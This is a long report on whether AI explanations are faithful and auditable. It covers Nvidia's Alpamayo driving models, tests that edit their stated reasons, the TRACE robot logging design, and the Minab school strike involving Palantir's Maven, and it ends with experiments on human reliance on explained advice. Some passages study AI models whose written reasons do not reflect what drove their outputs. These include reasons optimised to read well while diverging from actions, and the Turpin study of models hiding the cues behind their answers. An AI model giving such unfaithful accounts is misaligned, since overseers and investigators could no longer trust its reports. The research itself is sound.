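Nvidia used 700,000 labelled video segments to train the model to write reasons. Human annotators watched two seconds of video and marked anything that might affect the driver's next decision. They then watched the following six seconds, chose the decision, such as yielding or changing lanes, from a fixed list, and wrote a sentence connecting it to what they had marked. Splitting the task in two kept them from citing events that had not happened yet. Nvidia had language models such as GPT-5 label most of the segments in a similar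 way.

The labels are post-hoc explanations of human driving, recording what an observer thought had made somebody else brake or turn. A model that learns to imitate them learns what a good explanation looks like. Training on the labels also helped the model drive. On difficult scenes, the average error of its best predicted path was 0.87 metres, compared with 0.99 metres for a model trained only on paths. However, this improvement does not show that any given reason the model produces is faithful.

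*Alpamayo-R1* notes that training on examples alone can produce text that contradicts the planned path, so Nvidia added reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own outputs. A second AI model graded each reason from 0 to 5 against a reference answer. Written rules then compared the manoeuvre named in the text with the planned path, and awarded a point only if both speed and steering matched. The table shows results for a small version of the model.

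| Training | Quality of reasons (0 to 5) | Agreement between reason and path (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples only | 3.1 | 0.62 |
| Reward for quality added | 4.5 | 0.53 |
| Rewards for quality and agreement added | 4.5 | 0.85 |
| Rewards for quality, agreement and safety added | 4.4 | 0.83 |

When Nvidia rewarded only the quality of the reasons, the reasons read much better but matched the car's path less often (second row). How well an explanation record reads is therefore not a reliable guide to whether it matches what the car did. The agreement reward fixed the mismatch, but agreement is weaker than faithfulness, because a reason and a path can match when both come from the same images, even if neither affects the other.

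### Tests that edit the reason

Researchers test whether the reason affects the path by changing the text and keeping the images the same. Manalu and colleagues did this on 349 recorded driving events. Because any rewording can shift a path slightly, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. Nguyen and colleagues inserted false reasons in a simulator. Wagner and colleagues hid the text from the action expert in unusual situations such as road closures. Chembu and colleagues tried contradictory reasons in a single scene. All four teams tested Alpamayo 1.5, a later version that was also trained with reinforcement learning.

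| Test | Change to the stated reason | Effect on Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Manalu and colleagues | Deleted | Path moved 0.005 metres more than with a paraphrase |
| Manalu and colleagues | Decision rewritten, for example from left to right | Path moved 0.64 metres more than with a paraphrase |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Braking for a car inserted on an empty road | Car travelled 20 metres less in 5.9 seconds |
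| Wagner and colleagues | Hidden from the action expert | Average error fell from 3.30 to 2.95 metres |
| Chembu and colleagues | Replaced with contradictory reasons | None |

Nguyen and colleagues call the text strongly causal, while Wagner and colleagues find that the path depends on it only weakly. Both can be right because their tests differ. If the camera shows a stopped truck, the action expert can still get that information from the images after a sentence about the truck is deleted. A false sentence adds new information, and images of an empty road offer little to outweigh it. The simulator's graphics were also unlike Alpamayo's training data, which probably weakened its vision, so Nguyen and colleagues treat their figures as upper limits. They found that the text had less influence when the visual evidence was more prominent.

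When Manalu and colleagues blanked the cameras, the path moved by 3.28 metres. Rewriting the decision had about a fifth of that effect. The stated reason therefore seems to be one of several influences, and usually a small one. An investigator could not tell from these averages whether the reason stored from a particular crash mattered. They would need to replay the crash with the reason deleted, then with it reversed, and then with the object it names removed from the images.

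The earlier Alpamayo-R1 responded three to five times less than version 1.5 in the simulator, which Nguyen and colleagues attribute to its lack of reinforcement learning. Both their team and Manalu's tested a version of R1 that had learned only from examples. Nvidia also gave version 1.5 a stronger base network and more data, so training on agreement may not explain the whole difference.

Two other models responded to the text but hardly to its meaning. ORION, a driving model that answers a series of questions before it plans, shortened its path when Nguyen and colleagues inserted reasoning that had previously accompanied braking. Shuffling the words into nonsense had almost the same effect, and repeating the word "depicts" had nearly twice as much. Yet ORION's text matched its driving better than Alpamayo's did. In tests by Manalu and colleagues, the second model, AutoVLA, drove in its stated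 direction in 187 of 202 cases on one dataset, but changing the stated decision moved its path much less than deleting the text did. An auditor who checked only whether the text matched the driving would have trusted both models' reasons.

On the same check, Alpamayo 1.5 ended up on the stated side in only 71 of 155 cases. This may understate its consistency, because Manalu and colleagues looked only at where the path ended, and a car that nudges left around a truck may be back in the middle of its lane by then. Wagner and colleagues compared several steering and speed actions along the path, and found that the text and path agreed on all of them in 16 percent of scenarios for Alpamayo 1.5 and 14 percent for the newer Alpamayo 2. Nvidia got its score of 0.85 with a smaller model, more ordinary scenes and its own matching rules, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, they show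 that high agreement in a developer's test may not carry over to the rare situations investigators are likely to face.

When Manalu and colleagues removed the object cited in a model's reason, the new reason never included it, so the text did depend on the scene. The planned path did not always change with the reason. In one case, Alpamayo 1.5's stated reason changed from nudging right around a truck to nudging left for another vehicle, but its planned path stayed about the same.

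In another experiment in *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), Priyadershi and Frtunikj disturbed Alpamayo-R1's sensor data. The path changed 5.3 times more when the stated reason also changed. A change in the stated reason is therefore a useful warning while the car is driving. However, the result does not show that the change in reason caused the change in path, since a large disturbance would probably alter both.

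Wagner and colleagues argue that written reasons are more trustworthy for audits than people assume. In eight of the ten models they tested, the manoeuvre in the text was usually better than the path when the two differed. For both Alpamayo models, the path was usually better. Their argument holds if the auditor wants to know whether the model could work out what to do, but a sensible plan that the car ignored does not explain why it crashed.

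Language models have the same problem outside driving. Nguyen and colleagues cite an experiment by Miles Turpin and colleagues in which cues shifted answers by up to 36 percent, though the written reasoning did not mention them. In one version, every sample question in the prompt had (A) as its correct answer. The models then tended to choose (A) and wrote plausible arguments for it without mentioning the pattern.

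### Making the readable stage do the work

Engineers can also design a system so that its written reasoning determines its path, much as Uber's labels determined its predicted paths. Wagner and colleagues extracted the steering and speed actions from each model's written reasoning and used a simple motion model to turn them into a path. Planning improved for eight of the ten models but got worse for Alpamayo 1.5 and 2, the two best planners. A company with a good end-to-end planner might therefore have to give up some performance to get a readable one.

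Even then, investigators would get only part of the answer. For example, they could read that the network had written an instruction to slow down, but they would still have to edit the images and replay them to learn why.

### TRACE builds the record into the decision

Temel's design for robots, TRACE (Transparent Reasoning Architecture for Credible Execution), extends this approach from a single readable stage to the whole decision. It has four layers:

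| Layer | What it does | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Detects objects | Sensors and image regions behind each detection |
| Belief | Infers what the robot cannot see directly, such as a blocked aisle | Detections behind each inference |
| Action | Compares possible actions and picks one | Alternatives, grounds for the choice and conditions that would have changed it |
| Verification | Compares the intended movement with the actual one | Time-stamped record of the whole cycle |

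In one simulated case, a warehouse robot detected a worker 1.5 metres away and stopped. The record listed a collision risk of 0.70 as the reason. According to the record, the robot would have slowed if the distance had been at least 2 metres, and would have continued if the risk had been below 0.2. Claims like these are much easier to disprove than a reason such as "stopping for pedestrian", because investigators can move the worker to 2.1 metres, rerun the decision and see whether the robot slows.

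Temel ran 500 decision cycles in a simulated warehouse and reports that 98.6 percent of the factors behind decisions could be traced to sensor evidence. The simulation included faults that Temel set in advance, such as a 3 percent chance of a corrupted evidence link, so the result largely reflects those settings. Temel also reports that 98.1 percent of decisions could be reconstructed, but says 23 of the 500 records failed, which would make the rate 95.4 percent. Temel gives LIME and SHAP much lower scores, but did not run either method and estimated the scores from how they work.

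A larger weakness is that Temel counts a decision as reconstructable if the log contains the action, the alternatives and a rationale, so a false rationale would score as well as a true one. Unlike the RoboTIPS team with its recorder, Temel did not give the records to outside investigators and ask them to explain an accident.

TRACE's rationale should be faithful if the robot chooses its action from the recorded beliefs and alternatives. Most end-to-end models do not meet this condition because they have no separate layers for beliefs and alternatives. Developers would have to rebuild the model around such layers or add a program that fills in the record afterwards, and a record made that way would be another post-hoc explanation. TRACE allows a neural network in the perception layer, but the record could then show only which part of an image led to the label "pedestrian", not why the network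 assigned that label.

The records take up 2 to 5 kilobytes per decision, or 1.7 to 4.2 gigabytes a day. Records this small cannot hold the camera images, so investigators would also need the sensor data to replay a decision and check its stated rationale.

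## The Minab school strike and the records kept by military AI

TRACE would store the evidence behind every decision a robot made. The US military's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires less. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) was the version in force when the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026. It says the relevant staff must be able to inspect, audit and explain a weapon's technology and data, to a degree appropriate to the harm a mistake could do.

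### What the rules ask for

The directive covers autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further human intervention, and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets an operator has selected. Any AI in them must meet the five ethical principles the Pentagon adopted in 2020. The "traceable" principle requires that relevant personnel have an appropriate understanding of the technology and that its methods, data sources and design documents be open to audit.

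Such documents would help investigators learn why people built a weapon the way they did, but would be much less useful for understanding a particular attack. The directive requires the Pentagon's test office to set standards for collecting data once a weapon is in service. Unlike the UN rules for driverless vehicles, it does not list events that must be recorded.

A legal weapons review decides in advance whether the use of a new weapon would be lawful. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires countries that have joined the protocol to carry out these reviews. The United States has not joined but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. Under the directive, an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval gets a preliminary legal review before formal development and a full one before it enters service. The reviewers need to know how the weapon selects targets, how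 it performed in tests and how commanders intend to use it. They approve a type of weapon, so they can't check the target information that people will later feed into it.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at UN meetings in Geneva since 2014. In 2019 they endorsed principles under which humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, and accountability runs through a chain of human command. The principles do not specify any log, although holding a commander to account would be hard without one. An expert group had until 2026 to work out the elements of a possible agreement.

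### Changes to the rules in 2026

The directive did not change in 2025. On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by CSIS, a Washington research institute. The deadline was 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. A week after the order, Senator Gallego, a Democrat, asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the update shortened testing or restricted commanders' judgement (Gallego, 2026).

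Congress has considered stricter rules. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill would require autonomous weapons and military AI to keep records of target selection data and logic, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026). A separate bill from Senator Mark Kelly, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would also require records of "human operator actions", and would require the records to be good enough for a review after an attack. But this duty applies only "to the maximum extent practicable".

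Both texts would also create a central store of incident reports. Kelly's version would include cases in which software selected a target against the commander's intent but nobody fired. Military investigators could then learn from near misses, which the UN vehicle rules have left for a second phase. Congress had not passed a final defence bill by early December 2026.

It is still unclear which rules apply to software that only recommends targets. Directive 3000.09 excludes systems that are not weapons. The House Armed Services Committee wants the Pentagon to extend it to mission planning. An analyst quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* called that a "big change". If the analyst is right, the directive's testing and approval rules probably did not apply to the software that reportedly recommended a school in Minab as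 a target. The "traceable" principle probably applied, because it covers the department's AI in general.

### The strike on 28 February 2026

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, shared a block with buildings of the naval branch of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces. Just Security, a law and policy journal, notes that those buildings were a lawful target. At 10:15 on the first morning of the war, state media announced that schools across the country were closing. Some pupils were still waiting for their parents when the missiles hit about half an hour later. An Associated Press analysis of satellite images, published by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found that munitions struck at least five buildings in the compound.

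American officials have said little on the record. Hegseth told *60 Minutes* that the military was still investigating and that "we never target civilians". Central Command, which ran the war, declined to comment when *The Philadelphia Inquirer* asked whether AI had played a role. Hegseth later announced that a general from outside Central Command would lead a formal investigation, according to WFMD.

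A UN fact-finding mission concluded that a US airstrike hit the school with two cruise missiles and killed 157 people, 123 of them children. It also found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, because it was directed at a civilian building. These findings appear in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts of the dead range from 156 to at least 175.

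Nearly everything known about the cause comes from journalists citing unnamed officials. By 11 March, two such officials had told The Intercept (*Pentagon Report*, 2026) that the military had preliminarily found the United States responsible, which contradicted Trump's public statements. Later reports on how the school came to be on a target list agree on the main point, that a record was outdated, but each relies on a few people's accounts of documents that the public cannot read.

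### An old label and a lost note

The school building once belonged to the military base next door. It was fenced off between 2013 and 2016, according to The New York Times (2026). Satellite images show that the nearby watchtowers disappeared, three public entrances opened, a sports field appeared on the asphalt and the walls were painted blue and pink. But the "target coding" that the Defense Intelligence Agency gave Central Command still labelled the building as military.

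The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes reporting by the Los Angeles Times, says one analyst noticed the change and recorded it in a digital intelligence tool in 2019. The tool wasn't connected to MIDB, the official target database, and the information never reached commanders. MIDB dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times after the analyst's note, but nobody corrected the entry.

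According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three people told CNN about a different failure, in which officials ignored repeated warnings to verify outdated intelligence again, for the sake of "expediency". They said this directly contributed to the strike. The New Arab also reports that the Pentagon's target-development platform had built-in alerts for outdated intelligence.

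Both accounts can be true. Officials could have been alerted that their information was old without learning that an analyst had already seen the building change. But if the note was the main failure, the blame lies largely with those who left the databases unconnected for years. If officials dismissed the alerts, they knew they were relying on old information and chose not to check it. A fresh satellite image would probably have shown the painted walls and the sports field.

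The difference also matters legally. Human Rights Watch (2026) argues that the military failed to take all feasible precautions, so the strike was more than "a blameless mistake". A stored alert with the name of the person who dismissed it would strongly support that view, while a log showing that no alert appeared would weaken it, at least for the officers who approved the target.

### What Maven recommended

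The Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, combines data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify possible targets. It supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary by Brian Hudson. Maven is a decision-support system rather than an autonomous weapon, and it advised the people who chose the targets. There is no published account of Maven ordering or launching the attack on the school.

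According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg's sources said that military records still listed the school as an IRGC facility and that Maven included the school among its recommended sites for the first day. They also said that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. This would be over-reliance, which Hawley also found among Patriot crews. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, but this was his own assessment, not a finding of the inquiry.

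It is hard to tell how much Maven contributed to the strike, because a planner reading the same database by hand could have picked the same building. Investigators could correct the label to "school" and rerun Maven on the data it had that day. If the site dropped off the list, the old label caused the recommendation. No software test can show whether Central Command's staff would have chosen the site without Maven, but earlier target lists drawn up by hand would help answer that. If the school was on them, Maven passed on an existing mistake, perhaps faster than people could catch it.

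Maven also incorporated Claude, an Anthropic language model, according to The Decoder. It isn't clear whether Claude handled the school's entry. If it did, a replay would also require the same version of Claude, its instructions and the documents it had retrieved.

### How long people looked

Bloomberg's sources said Maven cut the time needed to prepare a list of proposed targets from hours to minutes. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, as saying that operators of such systems in general had an "exceedingly small" window in which to review targets. Nobody has published how long anyone spent reviewing the school.

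US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. A single team checking 1,000 targets one after another in that time would have 86 seconds for each, while twenty teams working in parallel would have about 29 minutes. But planners may have approved many targets weeks earlier, so the pace of the strikes gives only a rough idea of how long each review took. Without a log of the reviews, outsiders cannot tell whether a target was approved in a rush or approved long before and never rechecked.

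Central Command reviewed its targets before the war. It is unclear whether the command used target vetting, an optional procedure that checks the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who ran Project Maven, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence.

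Bloomberg's sources said that specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site either, and attributed this partly to staff cuts. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the Pentagon began a programme in 2022 that called for mapping where civilians were before an attack, and that the Trump administration ended it in 2025. Current and former officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian casualties over the following year. This is plausible for Minab, because a specialist looking for civilians would have had reason to question a building with a sports field. However, these officials had worked on such policies and may have regretted their loss.

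### The unpublished inquiry

Central Command had some basic answers within a week. In *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen reports for CNN that the first two stages of a damage assessment, done to determine whether the strike had hit and damaged its intended target, pointed to the United States. The third stage is a standard review of the intelligence, which Cohen's sources said in July that leaders had still not ordered.

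According to lawmakers cited in Egypt Independent, the general leading the formal investigation submitted a first version of the report in April, and Central Command then held on to it. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) describes a call for its release on 13 July. In October, Representative Jason Crow asked Hegseth for a publication date. Bloomberg's sources said that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections on 3 November. O'Connor found that the Pentagon had still not released the findings on 26 November, almost nine months after the strike. In 1988, the Pentagon released a censored report on the Vincennes within two months.

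Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and now uses more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which adds that the military has not officially accepted responsibility for the strike. Some targeting experts favour automatically checking targets against public sources such as Google Maps and having a person review any mismatch. That could help as long as the check uses information from outside the military's databases, because a second program reading the same outdated entry would repeat the mistake.

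### What an audit trail would have had to hold

In March, investigators did not yet fully understand how the outdated data had reached Central Command, according to The New York Times. A good audit trail would have shown this at once. It would have needed to track each piece of information from its source, through several databases and at least two organizations, to the person who approved the target.

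| What the log would need | What press accounts report about Minab |
|---|---|
| Source of each piece of information | Defense Intelligence Agency labelled the building as military |
| Date of the newest evidence | Images were seven years old |
| Conflicting information held elsewhere | Analyst's 2019 note sat in an unconnected tool |
| Warnings displayed, and who dismissed them | Officials ignored alerts; no names published |
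| Software version and recommendation | Maven recommended the site; version not reported |
| What the reviewer's screen displayed | Not reported |
| Who approved the target, and how long they looked | Not reported |
| Extra checks carried out | Use of target vetting unclear; civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site |

The age of information can be hard to record because a database entry can have different dates for the satellite image behind it, the day someone typed it in and the latest review. Staff reviewed the Minab building several times without updating the entry. If the log stored only the date of the latest review, the information could look recent even though the image was seven years old. The log therefore needs the date of the observation, and every system that copies the entry has to copy that date too.

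Suppose Maven had also displayed its reason for recommending the site, such as "listed as IRGC facility". If Bloomberg's sources are right, this explanation would have been faithful, because the label did produce the recommendation. It would also have made the site look like a sound choice. Adding "newest image: 2019" beside it would have given a reviewer reason to doubt the listing.

Warnings can also fail if they appear too often. In the mid-2010s, US target data on Syria was sometimes 10 or 20 years old, according to The Decoder. If many entries in the Iranian files were equally old, staff may have seen the same alert for many targets and become used to dismissing it. A log of all the alerts would show whether officials dismissed only the warning about Minab or hundreds of others as well.

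### Approval and judgement

Even a complete log of the review could leave the most important question open. Here is an invented example:

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 09:14:05 | Reviewer opens target 412 |
| 09:14:09 | Alert displayed: newest image more than five years old |
| 09:14:11 | Reviewer closes alert |
| 09:14:31 | Reviewer approves target |

The log proves that a person approved the target after 26 seconds and had the chance to read a warning, but not that the person exercised judgement. The reviewer may have clicked through without thinking, or may have spent an hour studying the same site the day before. A longer delay would be just as ambiguous, because the reviewer could have been on the telephone. The button presses recorded on the Vincennes tapes also could not show whether the crew had exercised judgement.

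It would be more useful for a military to record which images and documents a reviewer opened than to ask for written reasons for each approval, because reviewers under time pressure would probably paste in the same sentence again and again. It would also be useful to look at many decisions together. Suppose that 1 percent of a system's recommendations are wrong, and a reviewer has approved 300 in a row. The chance that all 300 were sound is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent, so the reviewer has almost certainly approved at least one bad target, even though it can't be identified from any single entry.

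Supervisors could also slip known non-targets into the queue and count how many each reviewer rejects. This would measure reviewers' judgement directly, which a log of approvals cannot do. They would need a reliable way to remove the false entries before anyone acted on them.

### Lost, captured and secret records

Investigators can usually recover the car after a crash, but a missile generally destroys itself and any recorder it carries. In Minab, investigators probably lost little evidence this way, because a cruise missile flies to a place that people have chosen beforehand. The decision to strike the school left traces in planning computers and databases, which survived.

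The loss matters far more for a weapon that chooses its own target in flight, because the evidence for its choice is on board and has to be sent home before impact. Suppose a drone's camera produces 10 megabytes a second and its radio can send 100 kilobytes a second. Ten seconds of video would take about 17 minutes to send, while one compressed image of 50 kilobytes, with 2 kilobytes of labels and scores, would take about half a second. Designers therefore have to decide in advance which few facts to send. Even those may not arrive if the enemy jams the radio. Transmitting can also give away the drone's position.

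If a weapon fails to explode, the enemy may recover it, and a durable recorder would then reveal how the weapon finds its targets. Encryption can reduce this risk. The recorder encrypts each entry with a public key, and only the matching private key, kept at headquarters, can decrypt it. However, the weapon's software and learned weights must remain usable in flight, so they need separate protection. Directive 3000.09 calls for anti-tamper mechanisms but does not explain how to reconcile them with an investigator's need to read the recorder.

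Secrecy is the main obstacle for the public. DefenseScoop (2026) describes the Pentagon as "largely unforthcoming" about which weapons have gone through the directive's review process. The EU's AI Act exempts military systems from its logging duties. Kelly's bill would give Congress classified briefings on its incident store twice a year but would not require the Pentagon to publish the incidents.

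There are good reasons for some of this secrecy, since a full targeting log could reveal informants, the quality of satellite images and ways to fool the software. But the Pentagon could probably publish facts such as the year of the newest image of the school, or whether anyone vetted the target, without helping an enemy.

It could also give an outside body a hash of each log soon after a strike, so that nobody could later deny that the log existed or change it unnoticed. Inspectors general, who investigate wrongdoing inside US government departments, would be an obvious choice to hold the hashes, but according to Allam, the Trump administration has fired several of them. A hash also wouldn't force anyone to publish the log. Hudson wants a rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm, but the United States has no such rule.

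### Testing or explanation

Some people think militaries should worry less about explaining AI and more about testing it. Tests can measure a system's error rate before it kills anyone, whereas investigators usually explain failures afterward, one at a time. A commander would have good reason to choose an unexplained system that was right 99 times in 100 over a well-explained one that was right 90 times. Directive 3000.09 reflects this view, with a whole section on testing and only brief references to explanation. But the Pentagon's 2026 budget request proposed cutting the test office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. The Senate committee's draft would make the same office responsible for ensuring that AI weapons work as expected.

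The argument is strong when testers know what can go wrong and can measure it. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites figures from 2024 that put Maven's accuracy at about 60 percent, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. This gap is a good reason to keep people checking Maven's work. But the reported failure at Minab came from a wrong label that Maven took from a database. Testers who compared Maven's recommendations with the official target database would have marked the school as a correct answer.

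A better test would cover the databases and the staff as well as the software. Testers could plant 20 outdated entries among 1,000 current ones, then count how many reached the final list. Someone would have had to think of this test before the Minab strike, but the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had given them a reason to in 2020, when it reported long-standing deficiencies in the database. Investigations suggest such tests because they show how a mistake got past every check. Publishing the Minab findings would let other commands and countries test for the same fault.

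Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards". He means studying what strikes did, which neither a laboratory test nor an explanation of one decision can replace. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), from the monitoring group Airwars, did this for early military AI in Somalia. It found that civilian harm rose when the technology arrived, and found no evidence that the technology had reduced it. The rise does not prove that the software was to blame, because the number and type of strikes may have changed at the same time. To separate these effects, analysts would need to know which strikes relied on the software's recommendations, which the military has not published.

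## Experiments with operators and passengers

If Maven had displayed its reason for recommending the school in Minab, the reviewers might have caught the mistake, or they might have approved the target with more confidence. Researchers can rarely tell from logs of real approvals which effect explanations have, because nobody knows at the time which recommendations are wrong. In an experiment, they can plant wrong recommendations and count how many people accept them.

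In an early Stanford University study, *Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014), 64 students drove a 12-kilometre course in a simulator built from half a Ford Mustang. The car braked by itself when a hazard such as a jaywalker appeared. One group heard a "how" message, "Car is braking", another heard a "why" message, "Obstacle ahead", a third heard both combined, and a fourth heard no message.

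Students who heard a "why" message, alone or with "Car is braking", rated the car higher on words such as "intelligent" and "reliable". Those who heard only "Car is braking" steered worst, running over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who heard both messages. Koo and colleagues suggest that "Car is braking" made drivers feel that the car was in charge, so they paid less attention to the steering, which was still their job. Those who heard both messages drove most safely, but the combination also made them more anxious and was not the message people liked best.

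Each group had only 16 students, and only one of the six driving measures, the road-edge count, differed significantly. The difference was significant at the 1 percent level, but with six independent measures, the chance that at least one would reach that level by luck is about 6 percent. A bigger limitation is that the simulated car was designed to brake only for real hazards, so the students never had to decide whether it was wrong.

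### Three things researchers measure

Studies of trust in machines measure at least three different things, and a result for one may not hold for another.

| Measure | What researchers record | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Stated trust | Ratings of how far people trust the system | What they would do |
| Reliance | How often people accept advice or leave the system in control | Whether the system was right |
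| Correct reliance | Acceptances and rejections, counted separately for right and wrong advice | Whether people behave the same way outside the laboratory |

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. It corresponds to justified trust. To measure it, researchers need to include wrong advice and know the right answers. Ideally they also record each person's own answer before showing the advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) uses that first answer to calculate the best result someone could have achieved by combining their own judgement with the advice.

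Stated trust is much easier to collect than evidence of how people use a system. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about what shapes their trust in AI for strategic decisions. Such a survey can show which systems officers would welcome, but not whether they would notice a bad recommendation.

### Explanations for right and wrong advice

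In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) measured correct reliance among 1,626 people recruited online. The three tasks were classifying beer reviews as positive or negative, classifying book reviews the same way, and answering logic questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT). The researchers chose reviews and questions on which the AI was about as accurate as an unaided person. It got 84 percent of the reviews and 65 percent of the LSAT questions right.

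Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which was a set of highlighted words for the reviews and a short written argument for the LSAT. On the beer reviews, people got 82 percent right without help and 89 percent right when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, which was better than the AI alone. Those who also saw highlighted words got 88 percent right, a difference that could easily be chance. The explanations did not significantly improve results on the other two tasks either.

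These averages combined opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the LSAT, an explanation of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, the explanation improved accuracy by 5 percent even when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues note that most people working alone had got those particular reviews right. The AI's mistakes may have been so obvious that participants learned to distrust it.

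The researchers also tested an explanation that highlighted evidence for the other answer as well when the AI's confidence was low. Participants then agreed with the AI less often in these cases, but they still had to find the right answer, and their final accuracy did not rise significantly. Even so, on the beer reviews, 70 percent of those who saw a version with highlights chosen by a person rated the AI useful, compared with 57 percent of those who saw only its confidence.

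Many earlier studies had found that explanations improved people's accuracy. In all eight that Bansal and colleagues examined, the AI alone was more accurate than the people it advised. In a study of fake hotel reviews, for example, unaided people got 51 percent right, people with AI help got 75 percent, and the AI alone got 87 percent. When the AI is that much more accurate than its users, anything that makes them accept more of its advice will improve their scores.

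### A worked example

Suppose a system gives yes-or-no advice on 100 cases and is right in 80 of them. A reviewer who rejects the advice gives the opposite answer. The figures below are invented.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Stated trust (0 to 10) | 6 | 8 |
| Right advice accepted, out of 80 | 70 | 76 |
| Wrong advice accepted, out of 20 | 6 | 14 |
| All advice accepted | 76 | 90 |
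| Correct decisions | 70 + 14 = 84 | 76 + 6 = 82 |

Because of the explanation, the reviewer accepts six more right answers and eight more wrong ones. Trust and reliance both rise, but the reviewer makes two fewer correct decisions.

If a better system is right 95 times in 100 and its explanations change the reviewer's habits in the same way, the reviewer accepts 95 percent of right advice instead of 87.5 percent, and 70 percent of wrong advice instead of 30 percent. Correct decisions rise from about 87 to 92 in 100, although the reviewer would get 95 right by accepting everything. The explanations are as misleading as before, but they improve accuracy because the system is wrong less often. At these acceptance rates, they do so whenever the system is right more than about 84 percent of the time.

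Even then, the reviewer approves more mistakes, about 3.5 in every 100 cases instead of 1.5. The extra mistakes may not matter for beer reviews, but they may matter more than the five extra correct decisions if a mistake means striking a school.

A later experiment, reported in *Engaging with AI* (2025), also found that explanations did little to improve correct reliance. Written and visual explanations each brought a small improvement that could have been chance, while displaying the AI's confidence brought a significant one. But confidence scores are useful only if they match how often the system is right. Bansal and colleagues had to correct their network's scores before displaying them, because the original scores were a poor guide to its mistakes.

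### Wrong explanations from a car that drives well

Someone supervising a driver-assistance system has to notice its mistakes and take over. A robotaxi passenger normally cannot overrule the car, so relying on it mostly means deciding to ride in it. An explanation that makes people comfortable could therefore be harmless for a robotaxi passenger but dangerous for a supervising driver.

Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, tested explanations that were wrong. They showed 232 people short videos of a simulated car handling situations such as a pedestrian stepping into the road. Each person watched nine scenes in three versions that differed only in the explanation.

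| Explanation | Example | Comfort relying on the car (0 to 10) | Would rely on it | Confidence in its driving (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road" | 4.6 | 37 percent | 5.2 |
| Wrong reason | "Braking, a cyclist is crossing the road" | 3.5 | 24 percent | 3.7 |
| Wrong action and reason | "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road" | 2.7 | 16 percent | 2.8 |

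People rated the driving itself as worse when the explanation was wrong. Their confidence dropped further if doing what the car had announced would have caused a crash.

Whether this reaction is sensible depends on how the car works. In Uber's test car, the label "bicycle" changed the path the software predicted for Elaine Herzberg, so a passenger who heard the wrong label would have had good reason to worry. In a model like OneVL, where a separate component writes the text, a wrong explanation does not necessarily mean the car is driving badly. Passengers can't tell which kind of car they are in unless someone has tested whether its explanations are faithful.

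The car in these videos always drove correctly, because Kaufman and colleagues had removed three scenes in which it did not. Relying on it would always have been safe, yet even with accurate explanations, 63 percent of answers favoured taking control. Wrong explanations made this under-reliance worse. Because the car never made a driving mistake, over-reliance could not be measured. The experiment also had no condition without explanations, so it does not show that an accurate explanation is better than none. People saw each scene three times, so they may have noticed errors in the explanations that they would miss on a single ride.

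Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan says in DBusiness' *Trust in Autonomous Cars Increases When Vehicles Explain Actions Before Executing* that timing also matters. His team found that explanations increased trust only if the car gave them before it acted. Explanations after the fact did not seem to do much. The drivers in that study sat in a simulator with a talking car, according to Newman, in *How can autonomous cars best communicate with drivers?*

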